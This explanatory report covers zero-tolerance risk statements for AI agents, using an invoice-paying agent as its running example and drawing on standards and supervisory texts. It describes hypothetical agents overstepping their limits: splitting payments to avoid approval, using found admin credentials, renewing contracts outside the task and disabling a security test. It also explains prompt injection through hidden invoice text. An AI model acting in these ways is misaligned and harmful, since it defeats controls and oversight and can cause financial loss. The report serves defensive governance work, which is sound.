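# Zero risk tolerance for policy bypass, privilege escalation and unaudited operations by AI systems

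## Risk appetite, risk tolerance and AI agents

Zero risk tolerance for AI systems means that an organisation declares in advance that it will not accept certain kinds of conduct by the AI it runs, even once. The declarations examined here name three. A policy bypass is an action that breaks one of the organisation's rules or avoids a check the rules require. Privilege escalation is gaining or using access beyond what someone granted for the task. An unaudited operation is an action that leaves no complete, trustworthy record of who did what and on whose authority. All three matter most for AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as code, databases and email.

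The wording comes from corporate risk management, where companies already made such statements about fraud, safety and the law. The sample statements in *Risk Appetite Explained Guide*, a handbook from Airmic, a British association of risk and insurance managers, include "no appetite" for fraud and zero tolerance for regulatory breaches. Airmic adds that such high-level statements should be translated into specific tolerances and limits, and most of the difficulty is in doing so.

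### The vocabulary of risk

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. It adopts, without changes, the International Organization for Standardization's risk management vocabulary, ISO 31073. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk more arithmetically, by combining the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. Few finance directors would treat a 1% yearly chance of losing £200,000 the same as a 50% yearly chance of losing £4,000, although the expected loss is £2,000 a year in both cases.

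Risk appetite is the amount and type of risk that an organisation is willing to take in pursuit of its aims. The main authorities nearly agree on this definition. One of them is COSO, a committee sponsored by five American accounting and auditing associations. Rittenberg and Martens's paper for COSO, *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (2012), describes appetite as the risk an entity will accept, "on a broad level", in pursuit of value. The paper separates appetite from risk capacity, which is the amount of risk the entity is able to support. A firm can be willing to take risks it could not survive. The paper's example is a defence contractor that staked the company on developing a new military vehicle. Its board knew and accepted that the company would go out of business if it failed to win the government order.

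Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has put its controls in place. According to the ISO vocabulary, it can include risk that nobody has identified, and controls do not always have the intended or assumed effect. An organisation that claims zero residual risk may therefore have a control for every risk it knows of and still not know how much risk it carries.

The sources disagree on what "tolerance" means. ISO defines it as readiness to bear the residual risk in order to achieve objectives, an attitude that is hard to distinguish from appetite. Rittenberg and Martens define it as the acceptable variation around an objective. If the aim is to deliver within two days, tolerance is how many late deliveries management will accept. Airmic treats it as the maximum risk an organisation will take on each relevant risk. Practitioners use "appetite" and "tolerance" interchangeably,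 and Airmic's own samples list "no appetite" for fraud beside zero tolerance for regulatory breaches, with no indication that the two commitments differ.

Airmic's definition of risk tolerance is the most workable for an organisation writing rules for machines, because engineers can build to a maximum and auditors can check it. Under this definition, tolerance is the limit set for one category of risk, beyond which the organisation must act. Appetite is the broader statement from which that limit derives. If tolerance instead meant readiness to bear residual risk, zero tolerance would, read literally, rule out almost any activity, whereas an organisation can at least monitor a limit of zero recorded violations.

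### From a board's statement to a working limit

ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors and risk managers, uses a healthcare provider to show how risk appetite translates into risk tolerance. The provider's appetite statement says that patient safety is its top priority, and that it must balance immediate response to every need against cost. Its tolerance statement adds the specific limits a ward manager would need to run a shift. Staff should see patients within 5 minutes of an appointment time and emergency walk-ins within 15 minutes, but management accepts that in 5% of cases a patient whose condition is not life-threatening may wait up to four hours.

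Suppose a manufacturer receives 20,000 supplier invoices a month. Its board approves a statement that the company will pay suppliers on time and has a low appetite for losses from payment errors. Sources differ on who should draft such a statement. Rittenberg and Martens say management should develop it and the board should review it and concur, whereas the UK's Financial Reporting Council, as quoted by Airmic, makes the board responsible for determining it.

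Managers then turn the sentence into a limit. They decide that no more than 0.1% of payments in any month, or 20 payments, may go out in the wrong amount, and they name the finance director as risk owner, the person with the authority and duty to manage that risk. Engineers build controls to keep the company under the limit. The payment system compares each invoice with the purchase order and refuses a mismatch, and any payment above £5,000 needs a second person's approval. The indicator is the number of wrong payments, which an accountant counts each month by reconciling payments against bank statements. If the count for March is 26, the company is outside its tolerance and the finance director has to act, perhaps by suspending automatic payments to the suppliers involved.

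The result reaches senior leaders through a risk register, a running list of risks with their owners, ratings and treatments. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft NIST guide issued for comment in October, Witte (2026) recommends using technology risk registers as an input to the enterprise's overall risk profile, so that senior leaders see a technical failure alongside their other risks.

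Meaning can leak out at each handover. The board spoke of payment errors, but the managers' limit covers only wrong amounts, so a payment of the right amount to a criminal's account would not appear in the indicator at all. The monthly count also includes only the errors that reconciliation finds. Replacing 20 with zero changes the point at which the finance director must act, from the twenty-first wrong payment to the first, and leaves both gaps where they were. (Whether "zero" is a prediction, a target or a trigger for action is a separate ambiguity.)

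### NIST's position on tolerance

The NIST framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" (section 1.2.2), so it gives organisations no official number for AI. NIST defines risk tolerance much as ISO does, as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, and calls acceptable risk highly contextual and specific to the use. Legal and regulatory requirements can influence risk tolerance, as can policies and norms from AI system owners, industries, communities and policy makers. NIST expects tolerances to change as systems and norms evolve.

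Under NIST's risk management framework, organisations should follow existing rules for risk criteria and tolerance where their sector, discipline or profession has them. Where none exist, they should define a "reasonable" tolerance before using the framework to manage risk against it. NIST concedes that while the problems of specifying tolerances for AI remain unsolved, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some contexts.

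In the next section, on setting priorities, NIST writes that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, because organisations cannot eliminate every incident and unrealistic expectations waste scarce resources. This warning is about spending and triage, and it does not forbid a firm from treating one narrow class of event as unacceptable. In the same section, NIST tells organisations to stop development and deployment safely when a system presents unacceptable levels of negative risk, for instance when severe harm is occurring. The framework can therefore accommodate an absolute limit on particular outcomes, but not easily a promise of no risk at all.

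This text dates from January 2023, and NIST is rewriting it. The framework's main page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, carried a notice of revision in 2026, but NIST had published no replacement by early December. The known instructions for the rewrite do not concern risk tolerance. NIST (2023) reports in a note on its web edition that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

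In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so newer American documents may use either term. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes agencies applying the order unevenly. The new term covers the same technologies as the old one, including quite simple ones.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for its examiners in November. OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and states that banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it. AI adds to risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. A bank following this approach could set a limit of zero on unauthorised actions by agents as a tolerance within operational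 risk, with the same owner and reporting as its other limits.

### An agent that handles invoices

Suppose the manufacturer now gives its invoice work to an AI agent. The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a mailbox or move money itself, so ordinary software around it supplies a list of tools. When the model outputs a request to use one, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model might request the newest email, then the attached invoice, the matching purchase order, the supplier's bank details and finally a payment. This loop runs until the model signals that the task is finished or the software stops it. The model produces each step from the company's instructions and everything it has read so far, rather than following a sequence someone wrote beforehand.

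The agent needs credentials to use the tools. These are passwords, keys or digital tokens that prove to another system which account is calling. Each account has permissions that define what it may do. The invoice agent's account might be allowed to read the supplier file, prepare any payment and release payments up to £5,000, but not to change a supplier's bank details. Each system can keep a log of the time, account, action and result. If the agent has to run code, for example to extract a table from a badly scanned invoice, engineers can confine that code to a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep it from reaching the company's network or files.

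An agent that pays invoices could breach all three prohibitions. Suppose an £8,000 invoice needs a manager's approval. If the agent splits it into two £4,000 payments, it bypasses the policy even though its permissions allow each payment. If it finds an administrator's password in an old email and uses it to edit the supplier file, that is privilege escalation. If it pays through an account shared by several programs and two clerks, the operation is unaudited because the log will show the payment but not who made it. None of this requires malice or an outside attacker. The agent might split the invoice just to complete its task while a supplier is threatening to stop deliveries and the manager is on holiday.

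An outside attacker can cause the same violations by placing instructions in content that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a fraudster sends an ordinary-looking invoice and adds, in white text on a white background, that the supplier has moved banks and that payment must go to a new account today. A clerk would not see the line, but the software extracts it with the rest of the document and passes it to the model, which receives the company's instructions and the fraudster's in the same stream of text. Developers train models to give priority to the legitimate instructions, which helps but does not create a fixed boundary between commands and data. Attacks on agents are now a subject of standards work. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of machine learning attacks, focused on agentic systems.

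The damage an injection can do depends heavily on the agent's permissions. The hidden line produces a bad draft if the invoice agent can only draft payments for a person to release, but it can cause a theft if the agent can edit the supplier file and release money.

### Why neither staff rules nor software rules fit

Companies already have rules for employees and rules for software, but neither set fully fits agents. An accounts clerk who reads "ignore your manager and pay this today" in an invoice will usually find it suspicious, whereas an agent may follow the instruction. A clerk who splits payments to dodge an approval can explain the decision, be retrained or lose the job. An agent can also be asked for an explanation, but its answer may not match the process that produced the action, and the threat of dismissal does not deter it. Responsibility therefore has to rest with a person, which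 is why the OCC framework includes establishing who is accountable for each system's use. Agents can also repeat a mistake on a larger scale. A clerk with a mistaken habit handles perhaps a hundred invoices a day, whereas copies of one agent can make the same mistake in all 20,000 of the month's invoices.

Ordinary payment software does what its code specifies, so engineers can review the code and test the paths through it. If an invoice contains a sentence about changing banks, the program stores the sentence as text in a field. An agent's steps, by contrast, depend on what it reads, and may differ from day to day even for the same invoice. NIST's framework lists related difficulties with AI systems in general, which may behave differently in real use than in the laboratory and whose complexity makes failures hard to detect and respond to. American bank supervision already reflects the distinction,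 since the OCC notes that the principles in its 2026 guidance on managing model risk apply only to models that are neither generative nor agentic.

The OCC observes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The most sophisticated system therefore does not necessarily need the tightest limit. For the manufacturer, the permission to release payments is a better guide to the risk than the choice of model.

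## What zero tolerance commits an organisation to

A board that declares zero tolerance for policy bypass could be making any of five commitments. The same sentence can express all five, so they are easy to confuse, but different evidence would show each one to be false. The table applies them to the manufacturer's invoice agent.

| Reading | What the company commits to | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
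| Forecast | The agent will never bypass a policy. | One bypass, even if nobody notices it |
| No advance acceptance | The company treats no number of bypasses as normal, and each one it finds triggers a set response. | An allowance for some bypasses, or a known bypass that gets no response |
| No exceptions | No manager may permit the agent to depart from a rule. | One signed waiver, even if no harm follows |
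| Punishment | Whoever is responsible for a bypass faces a penalty. | One known offender who goes unpunished |
| Direction of travel | The company will keep reducing bypasses towards none. | A count that stops falling, if the company named a rate and a date |

A forecast that there will be no bypasses is the strongest commitment, but no company can prove it, because a month with no known bypasses may have had some that nobody found. A promise to move towards zero is the weakest, because without a rate and a date, a company that had 40 bypasses in January and 38 in December could still say it was keeping the promise.

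Refusing exceptions is different from refusing to accept violations. Suppose a supplier's ordering system fails, and the finance director signs a two-week waiver that lets the agent pay that supplier without matching purchase orders. The waiver breaks a promise to make no exceptions but not a promise to accept no violations, since payments under it comply with the amended rule (though frequent waivers might weaken the rule in practice). Conversely, a company could forbid every waiver and then ignore the bypasses its auditors report.

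Punishment is less suited to AI agents than to people, because any penalty for a bypass falls on the employee who configured or supervised the agent. Fear of a penalty can discourage that employee from reporting problems.

From here on, zero tolerance means that an organisation accepts no occurrence in advance and treats each one as a violation that triggers a set response. An organisation can keep this commitment even though it cannot control everything an agent does, because the commitment concerns its own conduct. An auditor can verify it by checking whether each known violation got the set response. That response has to include something that makes a repeat less likely, such as withdrawing the permission involved. Otherwise, a company that found 300 bypasses in a month and promptly investigated all of them would have met the commitment.

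### How public bodies word it

The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises banks, also sets a risk appetite for its own operations. Its first statement, announced in April 2016, set boundaries of acceptable risk in key areas of its work (OCC, 2016). *Risk Appetite Statement Examples*, a page from the compliance software vendor ZenGRC, quotes the agency as having "no appetite for unauthorized access to systems and confidential data". The quotation is undated but probably comes from the 2016 statement, because it is absent from the November 2019 revision.

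The OCC's *Enterprise Risk Appetite Statement* (2019) has only three levels: low, moderate and high. The agency put unauthorised access to sensitive data and non-compliance with technology laws and policies under "low". At that level it will still accept a risk if the outcome is especially important to its mission and the possibility of failure is limited. The 2019 document does not explain the change from "no appetite" to "low", which a reader could take as a retreat or as a more candid description of the same controls.

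Both wordings describe what an organisation will accept, not what will happen. In February 2025 the OCC learned that someone was using an administrative account to get into its staff's mailboxes. According to OCC (2025), the agency confirmed the next day that the activity was unauthorised, disabled the compromised accounts and started an independent assessment. It notified Congress of a major incident in April, and its acting head promised "full accountability" for the vulnerabilities and for any missed internal findings. If "no appetite" meant that the agency accepted no unauthorised access in advance, the intrusion violated that position without disproving it, and the test was how the agency responded.

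The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Risk Management Policy* (2025) has a "No Appetite" level, below "Limited", "Balanced" and "High". The bank explains that at this level "any incidents arising would be outside of appetite", which is close to the meaning adopted here. But it describes one risk at that level by saying that deliberate breach of legal obligations "does not occur", which sounds like a forecast. After an incident, a committee judges whether the whole category of risk is outside appetite, using advice and context as well as the numbers.

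The bank applies "No Appetite" only to intentional violations and to fraud and corruption by employees. It assigns "Limited" to unintentional non-compliance, cyber resilience and appropriate access to information. IPC NSW, the information and privacy regulator of New South Wales, similarly declares a "low tolerance" for its own breaches of the privacy laws it oversees.

A scheme that depends on intent is hard to apply to an agent's violations. When the invoice agent splits an £8,000 bill to stay under an approval limit, the split is not an accident, but calling it a deliberate breach assumes a state of mind that nobody can easily establish. An organisation that wants a limit of zero for agents does better to define the forbidden action without reference to intent.

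Other wordings are looser. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, a professional body for family doctors, defines "No Appetite" as being unwilling to take on any risk in an area, but the table in its *Risk Appetite Statement* (2024) equates this with "Minimal to Zero Tolerance", so a manager cannot tell whether a single incident breaches the limit. Staffordshire PFCC, the office of an English police, fire and crime commissioner, includes "zero appetite for untested commercial agreements" in its scale for commercial risk. This limit is much easier to keep because the office decides which agreements to sign.

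An organisation that declares zero tolerance for fraud is usually promising to sanction fraudsters, not claiming to have made fraud impossible. *Risk appetite*, a guide from the accounting and advisory firm BDO, calls it "mostly an after-the-fact statement". A company that copies the phrase into its AI policy has nobody obvious to sanction, so it has to commit to a different response.

### The three categories

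In one clear case of policy bypass, the payment system rejects an invoice because it does not match the purchase order, and the agent enters the number of a different order that does match. OpenAI's August 2026 guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise*, describes a situation that could lead to another. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and text hidden in the project's files contains instructions to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. If the agent disables the test, it removes a check that the company requires.

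In a disputed case, also from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. OpenAI holds that the renewal should fall outside the agent's task even if the vendor and amount are permitted, because signing a contract has legal consequences. A manager could fairly reply that no rule mentioned renewals and that a lapse would have stopped the work. The renewal is not a policy bypass unless the company has a rule that only employees may enter or renew contracts. It may still be privilege escalation, since the company granted access to the payment system for invoices and the agent used it for something else.

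Privilege escalation includes both gaining access the task doesn't require and using that access. An agent that adds its own account to the administrators' group has escalated its privileges, even if it never uses them. An agent that finds a developer's key in a settings file and uses it to read the payroll has also escalated its privileges.

People disagree about whether an AI agent escalates its privileges when it uses access that the system allows but the task does not need. Suppose an agent has to summarise one customer's complaint, and its account can open every customer's file because the human staff work that way. The agent opens a second customer's file for comparison. Many security engineers would say that the agent crossed no barrier, so the fault lies with whoever set up the account. But opening the second file is privilege escalation if the task sets the limit on access. OpenAI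 uses this standard, writing that a running agent's credential "is not task authority". This report does too, so someone has to write down what access each task includes before anyone can identify a violation.

If the logging service fails for 40 minutes and the invoice agent keeps making payments, every payment in that period is an unaudited operation. The agent's actions are also unaudited if it can edit its own log, because nobody can rely on the entries even when they look complete.

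How much a complete record must contain is open to dispute. OpenAI recommends a minimum:

- the person or system that started the work, the agent's identity and the task
- the relevant context and policy, with sensitive content minimised or redacted
- the action and its destination
- required approvals and the decisions to allow or refuse
- the result and its material effect
- links to the organisation's other security records

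Suppose a log meets this standard, but a privacy officer has removed the text of the invoices. An investigator can see that the agent changed a supplier's bank details, which employee it was acting for and under which approval, but not the sentence in the invoice that prompted the change. The action counts as audited under the definition here because the record shows who did what and on whose authority, but the record may be inadequate for finding the cause. OpenAI accepts some of this loss because keeping all the content creates privacy obligations and a further risk of leaks. The practical answer is to list the required fields in advance and treat a record as "complete" when it contains all of them.

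### Why a missing record is different

Policy bypass and privilege escalation are actions by an agent that an investigator with good records can count. An operation is unaudited when there is no record of it, though the operation itself may be proper.

Suppose the manufacturer's agent makes 20,000 payments in a month, and the log holds complete records for 19,600 of them. Reviewers examine every record and find no policy bypass. Between 0 and 400 payments could still have bypassed a policy. Most or all of the 400 may be routine, but the company cannot show it. A claim of zero bypasses therefore depends on how accurately the company counts missing records, because the official count omits any bypass that left no record.

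The company can find the gap in this example by comparing its log with the bank's statement, but some actions leave no second record. If an agent reads a confidential file and the file system does not log the read, the company may have nothing to compare its own log with.

Violations can go uncounted for a long time. The intrusion into the OCC's mailboxes affected more than 100 accounts and lasted over a year, according to The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns*. For most of that time, a count of known intrusions there would presumably have stood at zero. Later, in February 2026, an outside researcher acting in good faith reported a vulnerability in the OCC's BankNet portal. OCC (2026) announced that it had fixed the flaw and "has not identified any unauthorized access by third parties" to confidential bank information. This claim is weaker than saying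 that no access occurred, and an organisation can support it from its records.

### Attempted and completed violations

An attempted violation is a forbidden action that an agent tries but a control blocks, while a completed violation takes effect. In OpenAI's example of the coding agent, the company's controls should block the unapproved component and the change to the security test, and the agent should be allowed to propose a fix but not to merge it into the main code. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but nothing harmful reaches production, the version of the software in use.

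OpenAI's term "maximum completed effect" means the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. The invoice agent can release payments of up to £5,000 without approval. If nothing stops it from making 100 payments of that size in a row, it can send out £500,000 before anyone else makes a decision. If the payment system halts payments at a running total of £20,000 until a person allows them to resume, the maximum financial effect falls to £20,000.

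Access to data matters as well as money. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. The reviewer can stop a bad email, but if the agent has already read a sensitive record, the data may still get out by another permitted path.

Suppose the invoice agent tries 30 forbidden actions in a month, and the controls outside the model block all of them. The company would have kept a promise of zero completed violations but broken a promise of zero attempts.

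A company that commits to zero attempted violations is promising that its model will never try a forbidden action, whatever text it reads. A fraudster could break that promise by sending one invoice containing instructions that lead the model to try one. The target also gives staff a reason to prefer poor monitoring, because better detection raises the count. Meeting a target of zero completed violations depends mainly on controls that the company's engineers build and can test. This is still demanding, because the controls must identify and block every forbidden action, but the company has much more influence over whether it succeeds.

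An organisation with zero tolerance for completed violations can use a rise in blocked attempts as a warning. The Reserve Bank of Australia sets two levels for its risk indicators, an upper limit called the tolerance and a lower trigger that calls for action before the limit is reached. A tolerance of zero leaves no lower number for the trigger, so the warning has to come from another measure. OpenAI counts a failure or misuse as an incident if it creates an unauthorised effect or "could plausibly create" one, which would include many unsuccessful attempts. A company that promised zero incidents under this definition would be promising much more than zero completed violations.

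The distinction works less well for unaudited operations. An agent that tries to switch off logging and fails has made a blocked attempt. But most gaps in a log involve no attempt, because they arise when software breaks or logging isn't set up properly. The company finds out only that an action took effect and the record is missing.

### A statement that someone can test

A typical one-line declaration reads, "We have zero tolerance for policy bypass, privilege escalation and unaudited operations by our AI systems." It doesn't specify which systems it covers, what counts as one violation or who has to do what when one occurs. The version below, including its numbers, is an invented example for the manufacturer.

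> This limit covers every AI agent that can act in our payment, supplier or email systems, including agents that contractors run for us. We accept no completed violations. A completed violation is an action that took effect and met at least one of three conditions: it broke a rule in our agent policy or avoided a check the policy requires, it gained or used access that the written task grant does not list, or its record lacks a field that our logging standard requires. We count each action once, even if it meets several conditions. The finance director owns this limit and reports the count to the board every month, together with the number of actions whose records are incomplete. When anyone finds a completed violation, the security team withdraws the permission involved within one hour, and the finance director decides in writing whether and how to restore it. Ten blocked attempts by one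 agent within 24 hours trigger a review but do not breach the limit. Only the chief risk officer may grant an exception, which must be made in writing before the action, cover one named agent and one named rule, and last no more than 30 days. Actions within its terms are not violations, but the monthly report lists them.

An auditor could test this statement in an afternoon by checking the violations found in the past year for one where the permission was still active after an hour, or where the finance director restored it without a written decision. Either would show that the company had broken its commitment, but a violation that received the promised response would not.

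The statement also settles some of the disputed cases. The agent that opened a second customer's file committed a violation unless its task grant listed that file. Renewing the subscription was also a violation if the task grant limited the payment system to invoices. Redacting the text of invoices is acceptable if the logging standard does not require that text.

The monthly figure depends on whether the company counts actions or causes. If copies of the agent make the same forbidden change to all 20,000 invoices, the company has to report 20,000 violations, even if a single faulty instruction caused them all. Counting causes would reduce that total to one and hide the scale. Counting actions is also more practical, because the security team can start as soon as it finds the first violation, before anyone knows the cause.

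## How a tolerance level is justified

The manufacturer's statement sets its limit at zero completed violations, and a board member could reasonably ask why. NIST does not prescribe a level, so the company must justify its own. It can compare the cost of controls with the losses they prevent. It can reduce the risk until further reduction would be unreasonable, which is the approach of British safety law. It can forbid the act regardless of costs and benefits, or it can take a precautionary approach because nobody knows the odds. Only a prohibition leads directly to a limit of zero, while the other approaches lead to zero for some actions and a higher number for others.

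### Weighing costs and benefits

An economist would pick the level at which controls and violations together cost the least. Let p be the chance that a single action ends in a completed violation, N the number of actions in a year and L the average loss per violation. The company then expects N·p violations a year and a loss of N·p·L. If C(p) is the yearly cost of the controls that hold the chance at p, the company should choose p to minimise

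C(p) + N·p·L

Reducing p usually raises the first term and always lowers the second. The company should keep tightening its controls as long as the next reduction costs less than the loss it prevents. Zero is the best choice only if, for every other p the company could choose, going from p to zero costs less than the loss it prevents, or C(0) − C(p) < N·p·L.

A hypothetical company uses an agent to tidy its customer database, and the agent performs 1 million actions a year. The company's engineers estimate that one action in a million will delete live records by mistake, costing $500,000 each time, so the company expects to lose $500,000 a year. Zero is plainly the right tolerance for these deletions, because removing the agent's delete permission costs only $4,000 a year, mostly in wages for staff who make the necessary deletions by hand.

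A second agent at the same company sends 200,000 emails a year. The engineers put the chance that an email discloses something confidential at two in a million, and the loss from each leak at $50,000. The company can therefore expect 0.4 leaks and a loss of $20,000 a year. Having a person read every email would cost $2 per email, or $400,000 a year, which is 20 times the expected loss even if the reviewers caught every leak. It would do better to review only the riskiest messages. Suppose 4,000 of the emails carry attachments to new addresses and account for three quarters of the expected loss. Reviewing those would cost $8,000 and prevent up to $15,000 in expected losses.

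The two cases lead to different tolerance levels largely because their controls work differently. Reviewers cost money for every email, whereas removing a permission costs about the same however often the agent acts, and it reduces p to zero in one step. Training and testing usually can't do that. Suppose the engineers had left the delete permission in place and tried to make the agent more careful, at $50,000 for each tenfold reduction in p. The cost would be C(p) = k·ln(p₀/p), where p₀ is the starting chance of one in a million and k is about $21,700. This cost grows without limit as p approaches zero. The sum of this cost and the expected loss is lowest at p = k/(N·L), or about one in 23 million. At that point, the company would spend about $68,000 on training and testing and still expect to lose $22,000 a year, for a total of $90,000, compared with $4,000 for removing the permission.

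Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, recommends the cheaper route, advising firms that fear losing a production database to remove the "delete verb" from the agent's tools entirely. Clinton is deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Clinton also warns that an agent that can use an engineer's browser or command line may be able to delete the database that way. In that case, the $4,000 has not reduced the risk to zero.

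This method's obvious weakness is that p and L are guesses. Few companies have enough experience to tell a chance of one in a million from one in 10 million, and their records may be incomplete. A company can partly address this by calculating how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. Removing the delete permission is worth the cost as long as p is above one in 125 million, so it would still be the right decision if the engineers had overestimated p a hundredfold. Reviewing every email is worth the cost only if p is above one in 25,000, which is 20 times the estimate and would mean eight leaks a year.

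This reply is more convincing for accidents than for attacks. An attacker who finds hidden instructions that make the agent disclose data will use them again, and could cause eight leaks in a morning. Clinton's default for a personal agent that handles email and also reads web search results reflects that danger. The agent may write drafts but never send them outside the company without human review. That review was not worth $2 an email in the earlier sum, but it makes sense if an outsider can change p.

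A company that decides against full review expects about 0.4 leaks a year, or two every five years. It can still keep its zero tolerance by giving each leak the set response, much as a hospital expects some medication errors every year and investigates each one. But the board should see the expected leak rate before it approves the wording.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law gives prevention more weight than a plain comparison of costs would. Employers must reduce many risks to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three regions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, traces this scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. The table combines the regions with the limits that Risktec,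 a safety consultancy, describes as generally accepted internationally for hazardous industries.

| Region | Yearly risk of death for a worker | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, in all but exceptional cases |
| Tolerable only if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Add every control that is reasonably practicable |
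| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep existing controls working |

None of the limits is zero. If all 2,000 workers at a site faced the upper limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, the operator would expect two deaths a year. Risktec explains that HSE first chose this limit because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced. The figure therefore began as a description of dangerous work, which is limited justification for calling that risk tolerable.

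Most decisions fall in the middle region. HSE judges them by principles drawn from what the courts have required of employers. The leading case is Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), which concerned a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer therefore has to show more than a slight disproportion.

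HSE has not set a ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, its nuclear inspectors suggested a factor of up to 3 for workers, about 2 for members of the public facing low risks and about 10 for those facing higher risks. Even a factor of 10 would not require reading all 200,000 emails, because that costs 20 times the loss it prevents. A $150,000 scanner that stopped the same leaks would be required at that factor, even though it would cost more than the loss it prevented.

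These numbers are hard to apply to software because they measure one person's yearly chance of being killed, and nobody has an equivalent scale for an agent that skips an approval. Safety professionals disagree about the limits even for industrial sites. In a paper titled *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note that HSE's 2001 document on the limits is widely used in industry.

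An organisation can use the same order of reasoning without the numbers. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* extends the three classes to risks that nobody can quantify. The manufacturer could sort its invoice agent's permissions in the same way. It might decide that no business benefit justifies letting the agent change a supplier's bank details, and that letting it draft payments for a clerk to release needs only routine checks. Letting the agent release payments itself would fall in between, and the finance director would have to add controls until the next one was grossly disproportionate to the risk it reduced. This method would justify zero tolerance for the agent changing bank details, a permission the company can withhold, but not for every policy bypass.

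### Prohibition by law or duty

Some limits rest on a duty or a law rather than a calculation. A hospital clerk may not sell patients' records, even to a buyer who would pay more than the patients stood to lose, because the money does not cancel the duty owed to them. A law can also ban an act outright, and a company then has no tolerance level to choose.

US food law has long included a zero-tolerance rule. When Congress tightened control of food additives in 1958, James Delaney, a congressman from New York, secured a clause that barred any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Under the Delaney Clause, once regulators accepted that an additive caused cancer in suitable animal tests, they had to bar it regardless of the dose or the probability of harm.

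The clause caused problems with pesticides. Regulators could weigh benefits against risks when they set limits for residues on raw crops. But if processing concentrated a residue above the raw-crop limit, the law treated it as an additive and the clause applied, so a pesticide that was lawful on fresh tomatoes could be unlawful in tomato paste. In *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), a committee of the US National Research Council pointed out that this could keep a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk off the market while older and more dangerous ones stayed in use. Chemists had also learned to detect far smaller traces than they could in 1958, so the clause applied to more residues without anyone amending it.

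In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to exempt residues that posed a negligible risk, which it put at about one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime. A federal appeals court rejected the exemption in Les v. Reilly (1992) and left any change to Congress. The Food Quality Protection Act of August 1996 then removed pesticide residues from the clause and required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's combined exposure. For cancer, regulators have generally taken this to mean a lifetime risk of around one in a million rather than zero.

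The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration relied on it to withdraw approval for the dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats. The agency said the mechanism that causes cancer in the rats does not occur in humans, but the clause required the withdrawal anyway.

Critics of an absolute rule can object that it ignores how large a risk is. It can force a company to spend heavily on a trivial risk while a larger, related one goes unaddressed, as the committee found with pesticides. Defenders can answer that ignoring size is useful when the people estimating the risk want a particular result. Under an absolute rule, a dye manufacturer cannot win approval by offering an optimistic estimate of the cancer risk, and a manager with a deadline cannot justify a policy bypass by arguing that it is small.

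The different outcomes for dyes and pesticides also suggest where an absolute rule is workable. A food manufacturer can leave out a dye, but a farmer who sprays a crop often cannot avoid leaving a trace. Withholding a permission from an agent is like leaving out the dye. A rule that no email will ever disclose anything confidential is closer to a rule against pesticide residues, because the company has to keep sending emails and cannot fully control what the agent puts in them.

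Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted, also bans eight practices outright, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The bans have applied since February 2025. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places has exceptions for a few listed purposes, such as finding an abducted child. The bans cover uses that an organisation chooses, so it can comply by not building or buying the system. They don't give the manufacturer a legal reason to set its limit on policy bypass at zero, since splitting an invoice is not a banned practice. A separate legal duty might give it one for particular actions, such as disclosing a customer's data where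 a contract or privacy law forbids it.

### Precaution when the odds are unknown

A company may have no usable estimate of p. Governments faced the same difficulty with environmental damage. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay "cost-effective measures" where a threat is serious or irreversible. Someone reasoning this way avoids options that could lead to the worst plausible outcome, without waiting to estimate its probability.

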